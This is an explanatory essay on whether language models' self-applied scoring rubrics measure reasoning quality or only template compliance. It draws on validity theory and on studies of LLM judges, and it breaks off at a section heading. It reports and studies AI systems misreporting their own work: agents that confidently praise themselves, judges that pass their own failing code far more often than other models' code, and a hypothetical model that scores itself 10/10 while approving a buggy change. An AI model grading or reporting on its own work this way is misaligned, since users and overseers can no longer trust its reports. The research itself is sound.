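# Do self-applied scoring rubrics measure reasoning quality or template compliance in language models?

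## What a self-applied rubric is and what its score could mean

A self-applied rubric is a list of scoring criteria that a language model uses to grade its own output. The instructions are usually in the prompt, which tells the model to score its answer on these criteria and keep working until the score is high enough. People who write such prompts hope the model will catch its weak answers before anyone reads them.

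That hope depends on a high score meaning that the model judged the matter correctly. A high score might instead mean only that the text includes the steps listed in the rubric, which a model can write without judging well.

### The procedure

Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to mark essays and other work that has no answer key. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents open-source software for grading text with language models, describes a rubric as a set of criteria with descriptions of better and worse performance. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, while an analytic rubric, the kind discussed here, marks each criterion separately, either as met or unmet or on a short scale.

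Before grading, either the user supplies the criteria or the model writes them. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which studies the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics, describes a baseline procedure in which the model writes the criteria after seeing only the user's prompt. It identifies the type of task and the stated constraints, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then writes four to seven criteria, each a question that a grader can check separately. The same model then uses these criteria to compare two candidate answers. In self-grading, the model applies the criteria to its own answer.

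Next the model answers the request, rereads its answer and gives a mark on each criterion. Then it adds up. In the simplest case the total is a weighted average,

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where vᵢ is the mark on criterion i, expressed between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, which take marks off for a named fault. Finally the model compares the total with a pass mark. If the total reaches it, the model stops; if not, it revises the answer or starts afresh, and the grading begins again.

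Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a version of this loop in which the user must supply the rubric. Its *Define outcomes* describes a grader that marks each criterion and returns its findings to the agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps). The agent then revises its work until the grader returns the result "satisfied" or the rounds run out, with a default limit of three rounds and a maximum of twenty. But the grader works in a separate context window so that the agent's earlier choices do not influence it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a command for pursuing a goal that also uses "a fresh model rather than the one doing the work" to decide when the work is complete. Anthropic had reason to separate the roles, because it had found that agents tend to respond to their own work by "confidently praising" it.

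In the strict sense, a self-applied rubric is one that a model uses to score its own answer. The same model may also write the criteria and decide when to stop, all within a single response.

### OpenAI's advice, then and now

OpenAI recommended a self-applied rubric in *GPT-5 for Coding*, a 2025 tip sheet for programmers using its GPT-5 model. Under the sheet's instructions for building a new application from scratch, the model should first spend time thinking of a rubric until it is confident. It should then think about what makes a "world-class" web app and turn that knowledge into a rubric of five to seven categories, which it must not show to the user. Finally, it should use the rubric to work towards the best solution it can find, and it must start again if the response is not "hitting the top marks across all categories".

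To finish as this advice instructs, the model must give itself full marks in every category. The rubric is also private, so the user sees the finished application but cannot tell what the categories were, how the model scored itself, or whether it scored itself at all. OpenAI said the instructions "can help" but published no test results with them.

OpenAI's advice has since changed. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warned that older prompts often over-specify the process, which with the newer model can add noise or lead to "overly mechanical answers". The warning covers process-heavy prompts in general and does not mention rubrics, so it does not retract the earlier tip. The guide keeps two of the parts that a rubric supplies, success criteria and rules for stopping. It drops the prescribed process, and for code it adds checks from outside the model, such as unit tests and build checks. OpenAI's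 *Using GPT-5.6* reported that leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by about 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal runs with coding agents, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of rubrics either. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* have the model run the tests that suit the change and, once the required checks pass, continue with the task unless something new calls for more testing.

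The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, contains no private rubric and no self-score. Its sample prompt still has the model assess itself, without a written scale, by checking that the work "fully satisfies what the user asked for" before calling it complete. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does the same in its goal mode. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and Codex uses it to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* states that Codex stops "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", and advises users to name commands or artifacts that prove progress. The model's confidence can then be checked against these. Without them, the question of what a self-score measures applies equally to the model's confidence.

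### A software change with a bug in it

Suppose a model must decide whether to approve a change to software that processes customer records in batches of 100. A programmer has rewritten the function that divides the records into batches. The new version is shorter and faster, but it drops the last batch whenever that batch is not full. Given 250 records, it returns two batches of 100 and loses the remaining 50. The existing tests all pass because they use 200 and 300 records. Anyone who runs the function on 250 records will see the fault, and the right decision is to send the change back.

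The model's instructions include a five-step template that is also its rubric. The model gives itself 0, 1 or 2 points on each step and may submit its review once the total reaches 8 out of 10.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| State the question | 0–2 |
| List the options | 0–2 |
| Weigh the evidence | 0–2 |
| Answer an objection | 0–2 |
| State the confidence | 0–2 |

In a hypothetical review of a code change, a model follows every step of the template and gives itself 10 out of 10. It states the question (should this change go in?) and lists three options (approve, reject, or ask for a rewrite). It weighs the evidence that the code is simpler, runs faster, and passes every test. It answers the objection that the function handles customer data by pointing out that the change is small. It then puts its confidence at 90 percent and approves the change.

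A correct review might consist of only two sentences: "Reject. With 250 records the new code returns two batches and loses the last 50." Marked strictly, it gets 2 points for evidence and none for the other four steps, which puts it far below the pass mark.

Correct judgment here means reaching the conclusion that the facts support and giving reasons that support it. A reviewer that rejected the change because the variable names were ugly would reach the right decision only by luck.

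### Construct, reliability and validity

Psychologists and educational researchers have useful terms for discussing what a score means. A *construct* is the quality that a score is supposed to measure. Reasoning quality, like mathematical ability or depression, can't be observed directly, so someone has to interpret the marks from a test as a sign of it. *Reliability* is the degree to which another acceptable grading would produce the same score. *Validity* is the degree to which the score supports the meaning given to it.

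*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, connects validity and reliability to two kinds of error. Random error makes scores vary, so the same review might get a 7 one day and a 9 the next. Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction each time, so repeating the scoring doesn't reveal it.

One can calculate a judge's reliability without knowing the right answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistic on which a value of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variance in the texts' estimated quality reflects real differences between them and 30 percent is measurement error. By convention, values above 0.7 are acceptable. But this stage of the method needs no human reference, so the "real differences" are differences on whatever scale the judge applies, and a judge that consistently rewarded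 tidy headings could get a very high value.

Showing validity takes more work because it requires evidence from outside the scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists several kinds of validity, two of which are easy to illustrate with the example. Content validity would require the five steps to cover everything that matters in reviewing a software change. Predictive validity would require changes that pass with high scores to turn out to have fewer bugs than those that pass with low scores.

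The psychologist Samuel Messick gave modern validity theory its usual form. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) rejects the older division of validity into separate types and treats them all as evidence about the meaning and use of scores. A score can miss its construct in two ways. It may pick up something irrelevant, such as the spelling in a history essay or, in our example, the presence of a heading that reads "Confidence". Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance. It may also leave out something essential, which is construct underrepresentation. The five-step template has no line for running the code, although doing so would have settled the question. The two faults often occur together, as they do here, where the approving review gains points for form and loses none for missing the bug.

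### Two readings of a high score

A self-score of 10 could mean two things. On the judgment reading, the model has examined its reasoning and found it sound, so the score depends on how sound the reasoning is. On the compliance reading, the score depends on whether the five steps are present, and a 10 means the model has found them in its text. The two readings make the same prediction for many reviews and opposite predictions for others.

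| Review | Score on the judgment reading | Score on the compliance reading |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the template, finds the bug, rejects | High | High |
| Follows the template, misses the bug, approves | Low | High |
| Ignores the template, finds the bug, rejects | High | Low |
| Ignores the template, misses the bug, approves | Low | Low |

Only cases in the two middle rows can distinguish the two readings, and ordinary use will produce few that anyone notices. A capable model that follows its instructions will mostly write complete reviews with correct conclusions, and a high score on those reviews fits either reading. Even a strong correlation between self-scores and correct answers would not show which reading is right if the model tends to skip steps on tasks that are hard for it.

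Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this kind of contrast into a definition. They start from a text and a criterion, and consider edits of two kinds. Some edits leave the correct verdict as it was, and under these a valid judge must not change its verdict. Others alter the correct verdict, and under these it must. For a given judge J, a text x and an edited text Tx, they define

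S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] over edits that preserve the construct,

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] over edits that change it.

They call S invariance and R construct sensitivity, and they prove that neither limits the other. A judge that returns the same verdict for every text is perfectly invariant and perfectly reliable, but it has no sensitivity.

Whether an edit to a review preserves or changes the construct depends on what the construct is. If it is correct judgment, removing the headings from a sound review preserves it, and replacing the sound conclusion with an unsound one changes it. If it is template compliance, the reverse is true. A self-score could therefore be a reliable and valid measure of template compliance and mislead only people who think it measures something else.

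In practice, a model judge can give steady verdicts and still miss changes that matter. Chen and colleagues tested seven model judges in four domains on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict, such as one that turned a claim about a single river basin into a claim about all basins. With the judges set to comparable levels of invariance, they kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it on only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have. The judges were marking claims they had not written, so these figures do not carry over to a model that marks its own reviews. They do show that we can't assume a steady grader is responding to the right thing.

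Either the criteria or the grader can produce a compliance-driven score, and the remedy differs. If "weigh the evidence" means only that a paragraph on evidence must be present, the criteria are at fault, and a scrupulous grader will give the approving review full marks and the two-sentence review almost none. If it means that the evidence must support the conclusion, but the model awards 2 points because the paragraph looks right, the grader is at fault. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) observe in *Outcomes*, a tutorial for Anthropic's agent platform, that agents are "good at producing things that look done", so such an agent will easily satisfy a grader that judges by appearance.

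The two readings can also both be partly true. Messick (1990) wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". Within one rubric, the mark for evidence may depend on whether the review caught the bug, while the mark for stating a confidence depends only on whether one is stated. The mixture may differ from task to task, and it may shift if a developer uses rubric scores as rewards in training. For example, the model might give reviews that complete the template 10 points when they are right and 9 when they miss the bug. The score then carries some information about judgment, but both reviews pass. If the same model gives a correct review without the template 3 points, completing the template adds seven points and catching the bug adds one.

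## What rubric criteria can register

The review that approved the software change scored 10 out of 10 on a template that doesn't mention batches, records or the number 250. A person could have written all five of the template's steps without seeing the code, and a grader can score them without understanding it. Other rubrics give the grader less discretion because their criteria specify what a correct review must contain.

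### Criteria that carry the answer and criteria that name a step

Some criteria give the answer by stating a fact about the specific case that a correct response must include. In a code review, "States that the new function loses an incomplete last batch" does this. Other criteria name a step, such as "answers an objection", that could appear in a good or bad response to almost any question. Many criteria fall between these two kinds. A reviewer who is given "Reports what the function returns when the number of records is not a multiple of 100" knows where to look for the fault but still has to identify it.

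| Criterion | Review that approves the change | Two-sentence review that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| States a confidence | Met | Not met |
| Answers an objection | Met | Not met |
| Reports the output when the number of records is not a multiple of 100 | Not met | Met |
| States that the new code loses an incomplete last batch | Not met | Met |

A grader can apply the last criterion just by comparing two statements, without knowing any programming. To catch the missed bug with "answers an objection", the grader would have to review the code to judge whether the review chose the objection that mattered.

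Whoever writes answer-bearing criteria must already know the answer, and people who ask a model to review code usually don't. If the writer has the answer wrong, correct reviews lose marks. A review could also list fifteen conceivable faults and include the real one by luck, so the rubric needs a penalty for false alarms.

### Checklists and experienced clinicians

Medical schools encountered the problem with step-naming criteria long before language models existed. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), an examiner marks candidates as they move through a series of stations, often with an actor playing the patient. The examiner may use a checklist, with items such as whether the candidate asked about sleep, or give a global rating of the candidate's overall performance. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared the two methods on people at different career stages in *OSCE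 checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Experienced clinicians scored higher than trainees on the global ratings but lower on the checklists.

A likely reason is that an experienced doctor asks only the few questions that will decide the matter. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents and 14 family physicians interviewing standardized patients to find out how the experts' style differed. They observed that experts interview differently from novices and that examiners' measures had not traditionally allowed for this. The two-sentence review of the software change loses marks on its template in the same way.

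Regehr and colleagues also found that experts' global ratings were more reliable across stations than checklist scores and had better evidence of validity, and that giving the experts a checklist as well did not improve their ratings. But *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing ultrasound scans of the heart, found that both a checklist and a global rating could distinguish levels of expertise. The study gives as a possible explanation that its checklist used five-point items, where most use yes-or-no items. If that is right, checklists miss differences in expertise because they mark each step only as present or absent, and they would miss much less if examiners could rate how well the candidate performed each step. The five-step template has a short scale, from 0 to 2, but whether that helps depends on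 how the grader distinguishes a 1 from a 2.

Global ratings do not easily solve this problem for a model that grades itself. They worked in these examinations because the examiners were experts who could recognise a good interview.

### Written reasoning and the reasoning behind the answer

A grader that marks a model's review has only the text, whereas someone examining a doctor can also watch the doctor work. The text may not record how the model reached its decision. The model might settle on approval as soon as it reads that the tests pass, then write out the options and the objection because the template requires them.

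In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that safety researchers have found cases where thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, do not accurately reflect the model's internal process (they cite, among others, Yanda Chen and others' 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*). They grade the traces anyway because they think a hard task forces a model to use its writing as working memory, so the traces should contain useful information. Their results give this view modest support. Across 14 models, trace scores and final-response scores had a correlation of 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, but neither figure differs reliably from zero.

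For some criteria, it hardly matters how the model reached its decision. If a review gives the output for 250 records and anyone can confirm it, the reason is good regardless of what happened inside the model. The process does matter for a criterion like "weigh the evidence", because a paragraph that weighs evidence shows that the model weighed it only if the paragraph affected the decision. A grader can't tell from the text whether it did.

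### Grading moral reasoning without an answer key

MoReBench is a large attempt to grade reasoning on questions with no answer key. Chiu and colleagues chose moral dilemmas because several conclusions may be defensible, so a grader has to look at how a response argues. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks an AI system for advice, and in others the AI system must act by itself. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, between 20 and 49 for each dilemma.

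Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for faults. The score is in effect a weighted average, as in the basic procedure, except that a response earns the weight of every fault it avoids. A model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues tested twelve judges against human experts and chose GPT-oss-120b, which was the second most accurate and cost about an eightieth as much as the most accurate.

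The rubric for one of their dilemmas mixes the two kinds of criterion. A team close to a Himalayan summit, where it could collect valuable medical data, must decide whether to go on when Alex, its most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Some of the twenty criteria make a substantive point about the case, such as that sickness in the strongest climber may signal danger for the others. But by a rough sorting, seven name steps that fit any dilemma: summarise the conflict, say that each option's implications need considering, weigh two values, recognise that several moral issues are involved, state a clear conclusion, explain how the reasoning justifies it, and confirm that it agrees with the values discussed. A clear conclusion earns the same 3 points whether it is to climb on or turn back. A response that did only these seven things and avoided the two faults listed in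 the rubric would earn 24 of the 51 available points, or 47 percent.

That neutrality is deliberate, and the rubrics do register some differences in quality. Chiu and colleagues had six experts write low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning on 30 of the dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly among the three levels. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions, which scored about the same as the first group's best (0.55 against 0.53). The absolute scores are harder to interpret. If 0.53 is a share of the available points, experts writing about 500 words missed nearly half of them. But the formula that Chiu and colleagues print can go down to −1, and on that scale the experts missed about a quarter. Either way, a good essay omits a fair number of points that another expert thought worth listing.

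### What models know and what they write

The strongest models did not do especially well on MoReBench either. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute this to the test. The philosophers had written lists of considerations and the models had written essays, so Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task. Seven models wrote their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and the MoReBench judge decided whether each model's rubric made the same point as each human criterion.

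| Model | Share of human criteria in the model's rubric (weighted, %) | Score of the model's open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models know the relevant considerations but leave many of them out of their answers. They argue that omissions do not prove ignorance, since a good analysis selects and organises its points. They also grant that listing considerations shows what a model knows, and that writing an answer shows whether it can organise that knowledge.

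Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the list format itself may earn credit. The prompt for the rubrics asked for at least 20 separate points that most good responses would include, which is close to asking for the contents of the human rubric. The judging task was also easier to satisfy with a list, because the judge had to decide only whether any item expressed the same underlying point as the criterion, even as a negation or a bad outcome, whereas an answer had to meet the criterion itself. Chiu and colleagues had already noticed that wordier models tend to score higher on tests of this kind because they have more chances to meet a criterion.

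The small models' results make this explanation more plausible. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its answers scored 18 points lower. Either the small model is as good as the large one at identifying what matters in these dilemmas, or a list of twenty-odd sensible headings captures most of a human rubric regardless of who writes it. Length alone can't explain the overlap, because in another sample of 100 dilemmas Gemini's lists were about as long as the human ones, at 23 criteria each, while GPT-5.4's had 36. A simple control would be to give the judge a list that the model wrote for a different dilemma and see how much credit it still gets.

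Zhu and Lazar also argue that a criterion's wording affects whether a response meets it. They found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model-written one made the same or nearly the same point, and had the judge apply both to the same response. The responses met the human criterion 81.4 percent of the time and the model's 89.4 percent. One pair concerned a research leader who may retract a disputed paper. The response failed the human criterion, which required it to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, but passed the model's, which required it only to acknowledge the legal risks.

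They then went through all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas. MoReBench had instructed its experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet, but GPT-5.4 flagged many as tied to a single line of argument and proposed replacements, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44 percent, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. One original criterion required the response to explain that refusing medication leaves the therapist without a clear path forward. Its replacement requires the response to address the practical implications of declining medication, including the effect on future care.

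Zhu and Lazar have a good case that the original was unfair, since an excellent answer might never mention the therapist's predicament. But the replacement only requires a response to address a topic, not to make a particular claim, and a response can address a topic badly. Zhu and Lazar report scores on the changed criteria separately for five models, and those scores rose from 52–59 to 94–97. Criteria that almost every response meets do little to separate good reasoning from poor. The rise alone doesn't show which set of criteria measures reasoning better. Rescoring the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality essays with the new criteria would be a fairer test, because the ranking of those essays is already known.

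Zhu and Lazar say that their rubric method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the considerations, and that their results leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. This limit is important for self-applied rubrics because a model that lists what a good review should discuss has shown only that it can write the template, not that it can find the bug.

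### Criteria that models write for themselves

Zhu and Lazar's data also give some idea of which criteria models write on their own. They compared rubrics from 11 models with human rubrics on 100 dilemmas and identified the criteria that appeared on only one side. Of the criteria found only in the models' rubrics, 45 percent concerned practical wisdom or framing, against 21 percent of those found only in the human rubrics. The models added 816 criteria about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and the humans added 102. Consequences, harms and benefits accounted for 15 percent of the models' additions and 36 percent of the humans'. A model assigned these labels, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the models' additions lean towards steps that would suit any dilemma.

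Any harm from this is easier to measure when one response is better than another. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing tests, keeping pairs that were likely to mislead a judge. In many of them, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Human annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. Seven models then judged which response was better with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with the human rubric.

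| Model | No rubric (% correct) | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. A model's own rubric helped DeepSeek a lot and the other models a little, but the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. The grader was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the criteria. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, and rounds of refinement did not help it either. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 percent with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric.

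Zhang and colleagues give examples of what the models' rubrics lacked. One user asked for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing information. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that assumed a rate of 3 percent and penalised the one that asked. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the response to admit that "all cases" was unrealistic, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries and penalised the response that admitted this.

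The human criteria in these examples contain the answer, or the important part of it. The annotators had seen no responses and had no official key, but they had thought about the request and noticed the catch. A model that misses the catch will write a rubric without it, and an answer with the same omission will pass. In the running example, a model that doesn't think of incomplete batches while writing its criteria may well not think of them while reviewing the code. This is an inference, because the models in RubricBench judged responses written by other systems.

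Zhu and Lazar's models captured over 80 percent of the human criteria, while the five rubric-generating methods that Zhang and colleagues tested recovered only 26 to 54 percent. The studies used different tasks and models, and also different standards for a match. Zhu and Lazar's judge accepted any item that expressed the same underlying point, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a strict matching protocol. Even on the moral dilemmas, a comparison based on similarity of wording found a close counterpart for only 53.5 percent of the human points. Zhu and Lazar warn that this measure can miss equivalent points, but we should still take "captured" to mean that a model mentioned something in the same area as the human point.

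Judges can also grade badly when the criteria are good. With human rubrics, no model in the table scored above about 85 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that noted a response had failed a mandatory requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

If a mark reflects the response, it should not be perfectly predictable without reading the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how accurately marks can be predicted this way. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge four other models' responses on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The pattern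 was similar for criteria drawn from research questions outside medicine.

Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few responses will give the exact starting dose of a second-line drug, but most will advise seeing a doctor. Bagaria and colleagues tried to avoid this confound by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge gave the right verdict on both responses in only 37.7 percent of pairs. It gave both the same verdict in 44 percent and reversed the two verdicts in the remaining 18 percent.

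A second test reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the response the same. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's responses and 32.2 percent for another's. These figures are weaker evidence, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a response that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives a wrong dose."

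The 493 pairs show that this judge often failed to respond to the text it was marking. They don't show that it was relying on the wording of the criterion, and differences in difficulty may still explain most of the classifier's success. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small, old model, and stronger judges may do much better. The finding nonetheless suggests a simple check on any self-applied rubric, which is to see whether the marks can be predicted before the model has written anything. If a model always gives itself 2 for "state the question", that criterion adds 2 points to every review and provides no information about any of them.

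### Grading with the answer in hand

The best evidence that criteria can make grading dependable comes from Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from physics to civics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered them. The same six configurations then graded every set of answers three times, including their own. They also graded a blank sheet and, for the questions that had them, the official answers. As expected, the blank sheet scored zero all 432 times, and the official answers averaged 99 percent.

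Differences between answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variance in scores for the six models' answers, and differences between judges for 0.2 percent. Most of the rest came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. More reasoning effort raised the marks a model's answers received by up to 14 percent of full marks, but changed the marks a judge gave by less than 1 percent. Expensive judges did no better than cheap ones. Lin also found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family, which is encouraging for using models to grade themselves.

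Lin removed parts of the rubric on twelve of the questions to find out which part was responsible. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the judges were interchangeable.

| What the judge had besides the question and the response | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

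The detailed criteria made no measurable difference once the judges had the official answer. Without that answer, the judges agreed less, their marks rose by about 7 percent of full marks, and their reasoning effort began to matter. Lin writes that grading then "turns back into answering". The marks still separated the six writers as well as before on a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, where a judge could work out the answer itself. On questions that a judge could check only against the key, the separation shrank to about a third of its earlier size.

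Lin's study shows that the models agreed with one another and treated the two extremes correctly. It had no human markers, so it doesn't show that a human examiner would have given the same marks. The comparison of questions with and without the key also relies on only a handful of questions that clearly separated the writers to begin with.

A self-applied rubric usually provides criteria without an official answer, a combination that Lin's experiment did not isolate. The only questions with published criteria and no official answer were three writing tasks, two in Chinese and one in English. Lin reports that the six writers' essay scores never differed by more than 4 percent of full marks, even with a rubric of 26 levels. Without human markers, Lin could not determine whether the writers were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart. So the 0.2 percent figure is strong evidence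 about grading against a known answer but very little evidence about grading against a list of steps.

The mathematics question suggests that a rubric without an answer might still work if the grader can derive the answer itself. In the running example, a model that runs the new function on 250 records while grading its review will get two batches back and can mark "weigh the evidence" accordingly. A model that only rereads the review can compare it only with the same judgment that led it to approve the change, namely that the change is safe.

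## How models grade their own work

Suppose the model that approved the faulty batch function gives its own review 10 out of 10. It may grade so leniently that it would have given anyone's review a 10. It may grade its own reviews more generously than equally bad reviews by other models. Or whatever made it overlook the lost records while reviewing may have made it overlook them again while grading.

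The same score can result from general leniency, self-preference (a judge's tendency to overrate its own output more than that of unrelated models), or a blind spot, but the remedies differ. Stricter instructions might correct general leniency, and a different grader would remove self-preference. Neither would help with a blind spot that the new grader shares.

| Cause of a generous self-score | Comparison that isolates it |
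|---|---|
| General leniency | The judge's marks for other models' failures, against the correct marks |
| Self-preference | The judge's marks for its own failures, against its marks for equally bad failures by other models |
| Blindness to its own error | The judge's marks for other models' errors on questions it got wrong itself, against its marks for such errors on questions it got right |

The model may miss the problem because it never checks for incomplete batches in any review, or because it could spot them but doesn't recheck what it has just written. Showing it the same review in a fresh conversation would help only in the second case.

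### Measuring self-preference against known answers

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured leniency and self-preference in twelve models. Every model answered the same tasks, then marked all the answers, including its own, one criterion at a time. The grading prompts did not name the model that wrote the answer.

On two of the three test sets, a program can determine the correct mark. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and each instruction is a criterion. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each criterion is that the submitted code passes a particular hidden test. Pombal and colleagues used 5,685 tests from 177 problems.

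They looked only at criteria that an answer fails, because a judge can overrate an answer only there. For a judge J and a model G that wrote the answers, the overestimation rate is

O(J, G) = (criteria that G fails and J marks as met) / (all criteria that G fails).

The self-preference ratio compares this rate for the judge's own answers with its average for unrelated models:

ratio(J) = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over all unrelated models G.

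Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated, because the judge may favour them too. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. General leniency raises both the numerator and the denominator, so a judge that passes nearly everything will have a ratio close to 1.

On IFEval, leniency was the larger problem. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, marked 98.6 percent of its own failures and 95.8 percent of unrelated models' failures as successes, a ratio of only 1.03. It still marked 89 percent of all criteria correctly because the models followed most of the instructions. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were so close to 1 that they could be due to chance. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong marks among just 32 failures.

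Self-preference was much clearer on LiveCodeBench, where eight of the twelve ratios were reliably above 1.

| Judge | All marks correct (%) | Own failures marked as passes (%) | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92 | 38.0 | 22.3 | 1.71 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 5.97 |
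| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.83 |

### How GPT-5 can be 97 percent accurate with a ratio of 20

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had by far the highest ratio. Its own code failed 337 of the 5,685 tests, and it marked 128 of those failures (38 percent) as passes. Unrelated models had 17,722 failures between them, and GPT-5 marked 252 of these as passes, an average of 1.9 percent per model. The ratio of the two rates is about 20.

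Those 128 mistakes barely lower the accuracy figure, because GPT-5 gave about 68,000 marks in total, most of them for other models' code. Even on GPT-5's own code, a judge that marked every test as passed would be right 94 percent of the time, but it would miss all the failures, which are what people use a self-grader to catch. GPT-5 caught 98 percent of the failures in other models' code and 62 percent of those in its own.

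For someone deciding whether to rely on a model's self-score, the overestimation rate on the model's own failures matters more than the ratio. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures as GPT-5, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it also passed many of the other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick passed twice as large a share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, but its ratio was only 1.34. A low overestimation rate doesn't make a model a good grader either. Qwen 3 235B has a low rate, but with 65 percent accuracy and so few false passes, it must have rejected a great deal of working code.

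Stronger models' coding mistakes may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that judges had more trouble with better models' failures, and tried to remove this effect in two ways. They grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them and recalculated GPT-5's ratio in each group. In the four main groups, from hardest to easiest, the ratio was about 14, 15, 7 and 0, so GPT-5 passed none of its own failures in the easiest group. They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Subtler mistakes therefore seem to explain a good part of the ratio of 20, but not all of it, although when two programs fail the same test, one failure can still be harder to spot than the other.

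### Medical answers and the Llama models

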